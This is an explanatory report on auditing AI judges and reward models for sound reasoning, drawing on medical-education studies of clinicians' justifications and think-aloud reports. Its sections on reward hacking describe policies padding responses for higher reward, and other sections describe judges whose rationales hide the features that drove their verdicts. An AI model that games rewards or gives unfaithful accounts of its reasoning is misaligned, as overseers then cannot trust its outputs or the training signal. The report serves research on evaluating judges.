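# Checking whether AI judges reach correct verdicts through sound reasoning

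## AI judges and the ways a correct verdict can be unsound

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges when no program can check an answer and human raters would cost too much, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is better or how many marks a student's proof deserves. To test a judge, they usually collect cases on which people have already recorded a preference and measure the share on which the judge's verdict (its final score or choice) agrees. This share, the judge's outcome accuracy, does not show how the judge reached its verdicts. A judge may rely on a shortcut, a feature such as length that correlates with the right verdict in the test data but does not justify it. Such a judge scores well until it is given cases where the feature no longer correlates with the quality of the answer.

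Medical educators face a similar problem when a trainee names the right disease for the wrong reason, passes the exam, and then misdiagnoses a later patient. Over several decades, they have developed methods to detect such faulty reasoning, and have criticised most of these methods.

### What a judge outputs

The standard judge in model training is the scalar reward model. To build one, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The number comes with no reasons. They train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a human preferred, and what counts in training is the margin between the two scores:

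m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If one response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the probability that the first is preferred is about 0.82. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the absolute value of a reward therefore has no probabilistic meaning, so a score of 2.0 on its own does not show that a response is good.

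Training minimizes the loss −log P for the response that the human chose. A margin of 1.5 gives a loss of about 0.20 if it favors that response and about 1.70 if it favors the other. The loss doesn't depend on why the human chose the response, so any feature that widens the margin in the right direction lowers it, whether that feature is accuracy or word count.

A generative reward model is trained to write out its reasons, called a rationale, before it gives a verdict. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to compare two answers, explain briefly, disregard their order and length, and finish with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie, though nothing enforces the instruction about length.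 The two types overlap, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. They differ in training, but both write a rationale that somebody can examine, which is what matters here.

### From test set to training signal

A judge's shortcut does more harm in some uses than in others. When a judge ranks finished models on a benchmark, the shortcut misplaces a few of them. When developers use a judge to filter training data or create new preference pairs, the shortcut biases the data. It does the most harm in reinforcement learning. Over thousands of rounds, the policy (the model being trained) writes responses, the judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy towards whatever scored higher.

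Suppose the longer response is the better one in 70 of 100 pairs in a fixed test set. A judge that only counts words then scores 70 per cent, and its errors are limited to the other 30 pairs. This shortcut looks harmless because length correlates with quality in the test set. But a policy optimised against the judge produces new responses in which that correlation no longer holds, because padding raises the reward whatever it contains. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the most common form of reward hacking, in which policies learn that longer answers reliably score higher, with no gain in accuracy or helpfulness.

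Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that outcome accuracy can reveal little about the soundness of a judge's reasoning. They compared RRM-32B, a generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general model acting as judge. The two judges' scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same smaller model under the same set-up. Reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests of science, coding and instruction following, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The judges' benchmark scores did not predict this difference, although two judges are a small sample and these two differ in more than their reasoning.

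Patching a known shortcut can also create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a scalar reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Responses shrank as intended, from a mean of 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed no such decline, so the penalty caused it. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the decline.

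Lamparth and colleagues also prove a general result. They construct four starting policies for which every score computed on the test distribution is identical, although training against the patched reward improves only two of them. Even knowing the true quality of each test response would not distinguish the four policies. The proof covers scores and surface features but not written reasons, so reading a judge's reasons might still reveal something its scores cannot.

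### Right for the wrong reason

In an invented example, a user asks how many days after 28 February 2028 the second of March falls. Response A is "Three, because 2028 is a leap year." Response B is a longer, neatly formatted list of steps that ends with the answer two. Response A is correct, and a judge could behave in four ways.

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict (A) | "A counts 29 February and B leaves it out, so A wins." | "A is shorter and sounds more certain, so A wins." |
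| Wrong verdict (B) | "A counts 29 February and B leaves it out." The judge then marks B as the winner. | "B sets out its steps in a list, so B wins." |

Outcome accuracy does not distinguish between the two cells of the top row. But if the correct answer in the next case is the longer one, the judge that counts days will still get it right, while the judge that rewards brevity will not.

Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with an unsound rationale "spurious correctness". In their illustration, a user says they froze during a presentation, and the judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies but justifies the choice by saying that the reply uses bullet points. They checked the two judges from their training experiment on three benchmarks. On one, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the reference explanation, against 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's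 share was also higher on the other two. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, prepared the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, so the exact figures depend on its standards.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the human expert. o3's rationale included the facts that the losing ads broke the limit and never mentioned the product's name. o3-mini's rationale listed as strengths the winner's emoji and its heading, which said the ads were under 100 characters, but included no check of whether they were. Wang and colleagues measure this difference by rationale consistency, the share of the human experts' reasons that also appear in the judge's list. They call the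 failure "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model feigning good behaviour during training. "Right for the wrong reason" is a better description, because nothing in their experiment requires an intention to deceive.

The bottom-left cell covers judges that give good reasons but reach the wrong verdict. In the table's example, the judge slips between its reasons and its conclusion. A judge can also reach a wrong verdict without making any such slip, just as a doctor who properly weighs all the available findings will sometimes miss a rare disease because the findings pointed elsewhere. Sound reasoning makes a correct verdict likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a check that treated every wrong verdict as proof of bad reasoning would mark some careful judges as unsound.

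### Three meanings of sound reasoning

So far, this report has used "sound" to mean three things at once: that a judge's reasons are good, that its verdict follows from them, and that they produced the verdict. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Substantive soundness requires the reasons themselves to be true, relevant and sufficient by an expert's standards. Relevance depends on the request. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels a difference between two responses as material if it affects factual correctness, valid reasoning or an explicit constraint. It labels length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. Length was therefore a good reason in the advertisement example but a poor one in the leap year example.

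A judge is self-consistent when its verdict follows from its stated reasons, which an auditor can check without knowing the right answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an audit prompt that instructs a model to check only whether an explanation supports the score beside it, and not to mark it "inconsistent" merely because the model would have graded differently. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI and expert grading of students' mathematics, includes worked cases in which the judge identifies the student's key error but still awards too many marks.

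*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides judging into choosing the criteria that matter, comparing the responses on each criterion, and combining the comparisons into a verdict. Bad criteria or false comparisons make the reasons substantively unsound, and combining the comparisons badly breaks self-consistency. The human preference label checks only the verdict.

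A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) define this formally. For anyone who already knows the relevant features of the texts, seeing the explanation should not change the probabilities of the possible verdicts. If it does, they take this as a sign that something outside the texts had an influence. This condition is weaker than the everyday idea of faithfulness, since a judge that attached the same empty sentence to every verdict would satisfy it. Tapwal and colleagues concede that nobody can verify the condition directly, so they test whether verdicts and explanations stay the same when irrelevant labels change. Often they do not, as in *The Silent Judge* (2025), where judges favoured responses with a recent date over responses with an old one and never mentioned the dates in their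 justifications.

The leap-year case shows that any one of the three properties can fail while the other two hold. Suppose one judge picks A because it is shorter, and says so in its rationale. The rationale is faithful and the verdict follows from it, but the reason is bad. A second judge correctly finds that A counts the leap day, then reverses the scoring scale and gives B the top mark. Its reasons are good and they produced the verdict, since A would have received the top mark if B had been correct, but the verdict contradicts them. A third judge cites the leap day and picks A, which is labeled "written by an expert". If the label is moved to B, the judge picks B and gives a new, plausible rationale. Its original reasons were good and its verdict followed from them, but they did not produce that verdict.

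The third judge is the hardest to catch because a reader would find nothing wrong with its rationale. A scalar reward model gives scores without reasons, so an auditor must infer what drives its scores from their pattern.

### Why look to medicine

Medical diagnosis suits the study of hidden reasoning because a diagnosis has a correct answer. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, observes that an examiner can mark a diagnosis right or wrong and then judge the steps that led to it the same way, whereas physicians can argue plausibly for very different treatments. Lessons from diagnosis apply more securely to judging a proof or a factual answer than to judging a poem, which is more like choosing a treatment.

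Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019), in *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, warn that examiners cannot observe a candidate's thinking directly and cannot assume that a correct outcome reflects sound reasoning. Examiners must still certify people, but they have time for only a limited number of cases, and success on one case is weak evidence of success on another.

An illness script is a clinician's stored mental picture of a condition and its usual symptoms and findings. If a patient started taking an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, six weeks ago and has been coughing ever since, an experienced doctor matches this to the script for a drug side effect almost at once. The doctor may deliberately compare it with other scripts only if something doesn't fit. From outside, this can look much like an AI judge's shortcut, such as favoring an answer because it has bullet points, since both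 go quickly from a feature to a conclusion. The doctor's reasoning is sound because ACE inhibitors do cause coughs, while the judge's is unsound because bullet points don't make an answer correct. Reaching a verdict quickly or without spelling out the steps is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning.

Outcome accuracy lacks what educators call response-process validity, which is evidence that test takers earn their scores by the reasoning the test is meant to measure. An exam in which the longest option is usually correct lacks it too, however well the scores sort the students. Thampy and colleagues recount how medical examiners in the 1970s adopted patient management problems, written cases in which candidates selected what to do next, to assess problem-solving. Later work suggested that the format probably tested only knowledge. Experts often disagreed about the right answers, experienced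 clinicians did not always outscore juniors, and the format declined. Similarly, 90 per cent accuracy on a benchmark for AI judges is evidence of good judgement only if the judge got there by weighing what matters in the responses.

AI judges are easier to test than clinicians in one respect. An auditor can run a judge on a case, change a single detail and run it again without the first run affecting the second. Tapwal and colleagues did this with pairs of summaries, hiding, revealing or swapping the labels that showed which system had produced each one. An examiner can't do the same with a doctor, who will remember the patient. Thampy and colleagues list undue reliance on recently seen cases among the standard biases of diagnosis. Medical examiners therefore have to compare different doctors or different cases, which also differ in other ways. With a model, the main difficulty is randomness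 in its output, which an auditor can reduce through the sampling settings or average out over repeated runs.

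## Asking clinicians for their reasons in writing and aloud

The simplest way to check the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis is to ask for it in writing. Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) did this in *Guessing right* because educators had long assumed that a student who names the right disease has reasoned properly, and the researchers knew of no study that had checked. They recruited advanced medical students in Munich to diagnose virtual patients, most of them short of breath. For each patient, a student read the history and physical examination findings, looked through test results such as blood tests, X-rays and ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), named a final diagnosis and wrote a justification for it. Most students worked through 15 cases, and a control group did 10.

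The analysis covers 148 students and 2,080 diagnoses. The researchers count 1,135 diagnoses as correct and 814 as wrong, and don't explain the remaining 131. Of the correct diagnoses, 1,042 (92 per cent) came with a correct explanation, 80 (7 per cent) came with an incorrect one, and 13 (1 per cent) were guesses.

Half of the 80 incorrect explanations showed a lack of pathophysiological knowledge (how a disease produces its symptoms). Another 30 per cent showed poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an ECG. In the rest, students confused cause and effect or never resolved their uncertainty. Errors were most common in a heart failure case, where 70 per cent of the explanations were correct, compared with 86 to 100 per cent in every other case. The share of students who solved a case did not correlate with the share who explained it badly, so an examiner could not have found this case by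 looking for the hardest ones.

These figures depend on how the researchers coded the explanations. Before the study, the case authors and a panel of physicians had decided which findings and key terms an explanation had to include. But under the published definitions, an explanation counted as correct if it contained no false statement, and a diagnosis counted as a guess only if the student said they were guessing.

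Under this rule, a student who wrote only "heart failure, because her ankles are swollen" would pass, since swollen ankles do occur in heart failure. But they also occur in kidney disease and after long flights, and the student has given no reason to prefer heart failure. The rule can also be too harsh. If someone builds a convincing case from five findings but misdescribes a sixth, unimportant one, the whole explanation counts as incorrect because it contains an objective error.

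The figure for guesses is the least reliable. The researchers designed each case so that three diagnoses remained plausible after the history, and estimated that a blind guess would be correct about 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, 13 lucky guesses imply about 43 guesses, or 2 per cent of all diagnoses. Braun and colleagues conclude that students rarely guess. They may be right, since students can also reason their way to a wrong diagnosis. But a student who guesses correctly and then has to justify the answer can usually find something in the record that fits, and has little reason to admit guessing. The cases were also part of a trial of teaching aids, including prompts for structured reflection, so some students may have explained their reasoning better than usual.

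### When omissions count

Other medical educators also mark students down for what they leave out. *Diagnosis Justification*, a grading form from Southern Illinois University School of Medicine, scores essays from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the range of diagnoses the student considered, the use of key findings for and against the final diagnosis, and the quality of the thinking. For weak essays, the grader also ticks faults on a list of nine. Only three involve stating something false: reporting findings the patient did not have, misinterpreting key findings, and misunderstanding how the findings fit together. Most of the others are omissions, such as repeating the diagnosis without evidence or ignoring the evidence against it, so the student who cited only swollen ankles would score poorly.

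At the same school, Williams and Klamen (2012), in *Examining the diagnostic justification abilities of fourth-year medical students*, tested whether such grading changes who passes. All 137 students in two graduating classes took a final exam with 14 standardised patients (people trained to act out a case). For nine of the cases, the students also wrote how they had used the patient's data to get from a list of possible diagnoses to the final one, and two physicians graded each answer. The physicians' rankings agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations of 0.75 for one class and 0.64 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The usual exam score and the justification score mostly led to the same decision. When they conflicted, the student would usually have passed on the exam score and failed on the justification score. The school's choice of pass marks may explain part of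 that pattern, but these students passed on an exam score that included the diagnosis itself.

Cianciolo, LaVoie and Parker (2021), in *Machine scoring of medical students’ written clinical reasoning*, refined the Illinois form to produce training data for a scoring algorithm, and published a sample essay for each grade. One case concerns a 45-year-old man with two weeks of chest pain on exertion. The essays graded excellent and competent for the range of diagnoses considered both conclude that he has unstable angina, a worsening shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and so does one graded poor. The poor essay cites the pain, the patient's risk factors and the ECG changes, all of which do point to the heart, but never considers aortic dissection, a potentially fatal tear in the body's main artery. The two better essays both give reasons for ruling it out.

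*Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance* (Staal, Waechter and colleagues, 2023) measured such omissions in 121 first- and second-year students in North Dakota, who worked through 10 or 11 simulated cases. For every diagnosis on their list, students marked which findings made it more likely and which less likely. Experts had prepared a scorecard of the links that a good answer required. Students earned a point for each required link, got nothing for leaving one out, and lost half a point for a wrong one. The researchers then scaled the score for each skill to a mark out of 10.

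| Skill | Mean score | How far justification falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible diagnoses | 8.21 | 53 per cent |
| Naming the final diagnosis | 7.45 | 48 per cent |
| Ordering tests | 5.65 | 31 per cent |
| Justifying the diagnoses | 3.90 | |

The abstract gives the gap as 30 to 48 per cent, which leaves out the largest difference. Much of the shortfall came from students omitting evidence against a diagnosis. They marked findings as raising the probability of a diagnosis 7.7 times as often as they marked them as lowering it, and they were no more likely to record counter-evidence when the diagnosis was wrong. Staal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which up to 48 per cent of third-year students gave no justification or a seriously deficient one.

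The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two students. Suppose a case has ten required links. One student records four of them, adds nothing false, and scores 4. Another records nine, adds one wrong link, and scores 8.5. Under the Munich rule, the first student's reasoning is correct and the second's is incorrect.

The 7 per cent from Munich and the 3.9 out of 10 from North Dakota measure different things. The Munich coders mainly checked one requirement for substantive soundness, that the reasons be true, while the North Dakota scorecard mostly measures another, that they be sufficient, by a standard that two or three experts reviewed. That standard can be too demanding, because an experienced doctor may settle a diagnosis on one decisive finding and see no need to write down the rest. The North Dakota students were also beginners, and their average includes cases they got wrong.

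Anyone who audits an AI judge faces the same choice. In Wang and colleagues' advertisement case, an auditor who looks only for false statements might approve o3-mini's rationale even though it doesn't include a check of the character limit.

The North Dakota study also shows that scores for the final diagnosis can miss changes in reasoning. Over the year, students' justification scores rose from 3.13 to 4.40, while their scores for the final diagnosis did not change. Some of the gain may be skill at filling in scorecards, since the students received feedback based on the same kind of scorecard after every case.

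### How a think-aloud study works

Clinicians write a justification after they have made a decision. In a think-aloud protocol, people say or write what they are thinking while they solve a problem, so that researchers can try to record the reasoning as it happens. Researchers have used the method on tasks as different as reading X-rays and answering script concordance tests, which measure how new information changes a clinician's judgement.

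*A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* (Yoon, Boutis and colleagues, 2020) followed the standard procedure closely. Seven medical students and four doctors with radiology training looked for fractures in X-rays of children's elbows. A research associate first explained the method and had them practise it on easy problems such as arithmetic. Each participant then gave a concurrent report by talking while examining the X-rays. If someone fell silent for about ten seconds, the experimenter said only "Keep talking". Before submitting the diagnosis, the participant also gave a retrospective report by going back over the case and recalling as many thoughts as possible.

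The researchers recorded and transcribed everything, and a clinician coded the transcripts line by line. The clinician could see the X-rays but didn't know whether the speaker was a student or an expert, or whether the diagnosis was right. After about 100 cases no new codes were emerging, so the clinician discussed the list with the team and recoded every case. The clinician identified four kinds of thinking: seeing the abnormality at a glance, searching deliberately, applying a rule (for instance, drawing an imaginary line down the upper arm bone to see whether the end is out of place), and remembering an earlier case.

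A researcher's own expectations can enter the data most easily during coding, so a second coder is a common safeguard. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) had a second person code a fifth of their transcripts. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was high for both things they coded (0.84 and 0.85), but both coders knew the hypotheses, so they could have shared a bias.

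The wording of the instructions matters too. Nurek and Kostopoulou told their participants to report whatever was on their minds and not to explain it. This instruction is based on a theory of what people are able to report, though it may seem perverse to an examiner, who wants the explanation.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, start from short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head briefly holds 315 (7 times 45) in that store before reaching 765, and can report that step. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to report, because they retrieve 7 directly from long-term memory.

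It follows that thinking aloud should slow people down slightly but leave the steps of their thinking unchanged, because they only put into words what they are already attending to. Asking people to explain their thinking should change those steps, because they must then bring in information they would otherwise have ignored. Reports after the event should be accurate if people give them immediately and describe one particular episode, but much less accurate if they give them later or describe how they "generally" do such tasks, because they will then fill the gaps by inference.

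For evidence, Ericsson and Simon point to experiments in which people's words closely matched their actions. In one, people sorting cards stated the rules they were using, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But the rules were simple and participants had to work them out consciously, which makes the task different from diagnosing a breathless patient.

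Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had come to a much gloomier view three years earlier. They argued that people often cannot tell what caused their judgements, and instead offer a cause that seems plausible. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by to pick the pair of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it. (The order of the answers is also one of the influences that the MT-Bench prompt instructs an AI judge to disregard.)

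Forgetting does not explain such results. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Having learned "ocean–moon", for example, a student was more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they did not know that the pairs had affected their answers, which they explained by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

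The most relevant study here used a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some of the 152 readers saw a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how strongly the scene moved readers, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted almost the same effect. Those who had read the passage therefore knew no more about its influence than those who were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same everyday theory about what moves readers. On this view, even an accurate report may be right only because the true cause happens to be the plausible one.

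They acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the researchers had varied. The results also don't show that people could never report such influences, for instance if somebody interrupted them while they were deciding.

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of this evidence came from procedures under which their theory predicts poor reports. The questions often came too late, or people could answer them without consulting their memory. Some questions required a comparison that nobody had made, since a reader who saw one version of the scene has no memory of how the other version felt. The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate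 results of their thinking.

This reply defends the concurrent report well as a record of attention, but it is less useful for finding shortcuts. If the shoppers never noticed that position was affecting them, they would not have mentioned it while thinking aloud either. Ericsson and Simon accept an older psychologist's warning that a protocol is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it leaves out. Their argument also depends on how human short-term memory works, so it does not support relying on a language model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer), even if that looks like a concurrent report.

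Written justifications are weaker evidence of how students reached a diagnosis, because they answer a "why" question after the decision, and students know what a good answer looks like. A student who recognises heart failure from a single cue can then write out the textbook reasons. The 92 per cent in Munich is therefore evidence that most students who got the diagnosis right could give true reasons for it, but only weak evidence that those reasons led them to it. In the terms used for AI judges, a written justification tests substantive soundness but doesn't establish faithfulness.

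### Whether speaking changes the thinking

Even an honest and complete report would be misleading if speaking altered the reasoning. Psychologists call this reactivity, and they usually test for it by comparing people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled many such comparisons in a 2011 meta-analysis and found that thinking aloud did not change how well people performed. Later experimenters have challenged the general claim, mostly with face recognition and insight puzzles, where people find it hard to describe how they reached a solution.

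The meta-analysis is less conclusive than it seems because it mainly measures performance. Two groups can be equally accurate and still reach their answers differently, which is why outcome accuracy was distrusted to begin with. A better test would compare some feature of the groups' reasoning.

Nurek and Kostopoulou came close to such a test. They studied a known bias in which doctors who already favour a diagnosis read new evidence as supporting it. Fifty British family physicians worked through two cases online while talking to a researcher by telephone. One patient was breathless, from either heart failure or chronic lung disease, and the other was tired, from either diabetes or depression. Each case opened with three findings that pointed strongly to one of the two diagnoses. Four or five neutral findings followed, each supporting both diagnoses equally. The physicians rated every finding,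 and the researchers measured bias as the difference between these ratings and those of other physicians who had not formed a preference.

Half of the physicians rated each finding on a single 21-point scale, from "favors diagnosis A" to "favors diagnosis B". Their average bias was 1.24 points, close to the 1.38 points among 102 physicians who had done the same cases in silence. The other half rated the support for each diagnosis separately. Their bias towards the favoured diagnosis was 0.71 points, against 0.34 in silence. That difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only 25 physicians, too few to rule out a real increase.

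What physicians said aloud tracked the bias in their ratings. In the group with separate scales, physicians spoke of a finding as supporting the favoured diagnosis 78 per cent of the time when their rating was biased towards that diagnosis, and 50 per cent of the time when it was not. They spoke of a finding as not supporting the other diagnosis 38 per cent of the time when their rating was biased against that diagnosis, and 9 per cent of the time when it was not.

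But a physician could show the first of these patterns without saying anything false, because each neutral finding did fit the favoured diagnosis. Someone who read a single transcript would have found little wrong with it. The researchers could see the bias only because they had many transcripts and a baseline from doctors who favoured no diagnosis.

The form of the question also changed what physicians said. Those who rated the two diagnoses separately spoke against the less favoured one on 26 per cent of findings, compared with 7 per cent among those who used the single scale. The separate scales may have drawn attention to a diagnosis that physicians would otherwise have passed over. An LLM judge that grades each answer separately might likewise produce criticisms it would not have written when choosing between them, so auditors should be wary of comparing rationales across prompt formats.

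The method also makes it harder to recruit participants. Only 27 of the 287 physicians the researchers emailed took part, whereas nearly half had responded in their earlier studies, which didn't involve speaking. The longer session and the fixed appointment probably put people off, and some may not have wanted a stranger to record them thinking aloud.

### What fast recognition leaves out

In *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, Durning, Dong and colleagues (2015) asked 22 certified specialists in internal medicine to answer 32 multiple-choice questions from national exams. The doctors had up to 60 seconds to read each question and 7 seconds to choose one of five answers. They described their thinking only afterwards, because the researchers feared that talking during the task would disrupt quick recognition. Two coders then classified each description as non-analytic, analytic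 or a combination of the two. They coded "So, it is clear that this patient has heart failure" as non-analytic, meaning that the doctor had recognised a pattern. Weighing two options against each other counted as analytic.

| Reasoning described | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-analytic | 56 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Combined | 30 per cent | 29 per cent |
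| Analytic | 7 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Guess | 4 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Could not be coded | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |

The specialists averaged 13.55 correct answers out of 32 because the researchers deliberately included many hard questions. Adjusting for that low score, non-analytic answers were right about 55 per cent of the time, combined ones about 43 per cent and analytic ones about 24 per cent. Durning and colleagues give higher figures, around 60, 50 and 30 to 35 per cent, which would be correct only if right and wrong answers had been equally common.

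Most of the experts' correct answers came with little or no visible weighing of alternatives, so an examiner who treated a short explanation as a sign of poor reasoning would mark down many of the best answers. The results don't show that analysis makes doctors worse, since the doctors probably recognised the problems they had met before and analysed the ones they hadn't. The coding may also exaggerate the contrast, because a doctor who feels sure of an answer will describe it in one sentence, while a doctor who feels unsure will mention the alternatives.

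Ericsson and Simon's theory explains why such reports are short. Direct recognition can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its intermediate steps never enter short-term memory, so the person can report only the result. Practice has a similar effect, because steps that a beginner takes one at a time become automatic. Yoon and colleagues found that experts saw the answer at a glance significantly more often than students did, although the experts also searched deliberately and applied rules more often. A doctor's verbal report therefore tends to omit the reasoning that the doctor has practiced most.

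Two doctors may both say, correctly, that a breathless patient clearly has heart failure. One has recognised a typical combination of symptoms and test results. The other has heart failure in mind after seeing three patients with it that week. Their transcripts could be identical, and both can give the same textbook reasons if an examiner asks why. Testing both doctors on a patient whose breathlessness has a different cause would reveal more, because the second doctor is likely to diagnose heart failure again. With enough such patients, an examiner could also compare the weight each doctor claims to give a finding with the weight implied by their decisions.

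## Comparing an AI judge's stated reasons with those of experts

Examiners can grade a language model's written justification much as they grade a student's. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that tests whether readers can interpret medical images such as scans. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties. They then read GPT-4V's responses alongside the journal's official explanations and marked each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

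GPT-4V chose the right answer to 81.6 per cent of the questions. The physicians scored 77.8 per cent without looking anything up and 95.2 per cent when they could. But 35.5 per cent of GPT-4V's correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The physicians faulted its description of the image in 27.2 per cent of correct answers, its reasoning in 12.4 per cent and its medical knowledge in 8.9 per cent. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, a later study using the US medical licensing exam, rated the explanations behind correct answers more favourably but also reported invented details and misread images.

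The flaw rate depended on who was grading. When additional physicians regraded the 34 general internal medicine cases, their agreement with the original grader ranged from a kappa of 0.47 for image descriptions to 0.70 for reasoning. Across the specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A grader who doesn't know the answer may not notice a bad argument for it, so a low flaw rate can mean that the grader lacked expertise.

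It is also too expensive to have specialists read every rationale that an AI judge writes. Researchers have therefore begun to collect human experts' reasons once and use software to compare many judges' rationales with those reasons.

### Turning comments into a checklist

Wang and colleagues built such a system, called MetaJudge, to calculate rationale consistency. They took their cases from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another team's dataset of more than 40,000 samples in which people compared two responses and explained their preferences. They sampled 250 cases from each of four areas: code, general conversation, science and technical subjects, and languages other than English.

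MetaJudge first uses GPT-5 to split the annotators' free-form comments into "atomic" reasons, each making a single point. GPT-5 is instructed to keep only specific points that identify a problem, merge duplicates, and discard vague impressions and conflicting statements. It may add detail from the responses to make a vague comment concrete, but it may not add its own criticisms. The researchers read 93 of the resulting lists and judged them faithful to the original comments. They kept only cases with three to seven reasons because they found that shorter or longer lists often came from poor feedback. The benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 cases with an average of 4.37 reasons each.

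The judge under test then compares the same two responses. Before giving its verdict, it lists its reasons in order of importance. The researchers fix the length of the list, for example at five, so that a judge can't raise its score just by listing more reasons.

Next, another language model, the evaluator, looks for each human reason in the judge's list and scores the match from 0 to 1. A human reason scores 1 if the judge states it with all its key conditions and evidence, 0.75 if the judge captures the main point but leaves out minor details, and 0.25 if the judge only touches on the issue. It scores 0 if the judge omits it, contradicts it or states it too vaguely. For example, "The code has a logical error" is too vague because it doesn't say where the error is.

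Finally, MetaJudge pairs up the two lists. Each reason can be used only once, which prevents a judge from matching several human reasons with one broad complaint. The total for a case is the highest sum that any such pairing can produce:

S = max over pairings π of Σ s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is the score for the match between human reason i and judge's reason j. In an invented case, a judge's top reason matches human reason 1 at 0.75 and human reason 2 at 0.5. Its next reason matches human reason 1 at 0.5 and human reason 2 not at all. Pairing them in order gives 0.75, but crossing them over gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so S is 1.0. (The published prompt asks the evaluator only for the best match to each human reason, so in practice MetaJudge may miss some of these crossed pairings.)

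Rationale consistency divides each total by the number of human reasons in that case, n, and averages the results over all N cases:

RC = (1/N) × Σ S/n

This is a form of recall, the share of the items on a reference list that a judge finds. Wang and colleagues call it "soft" because a partial match earns partial credit. A judge limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 0.71, on a case with seven human reasons, so even a perfect judge would average slightly below 1.

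### The advertising example in full

The case of the advertisements for Tips shows how this scoring works. Besides keeping to the limit, the ads had to tell people to play the game "in advance" to relieve stress. The human experts and both models preferred response B, and the experts' comments produced four reasons:

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | 1 | 0 |
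| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad | 0 | 0 |
| A's ads exceed 100 characters | 1 | 0 |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | 1 | 0 |
| Share recovered | 0.75 | 0 |

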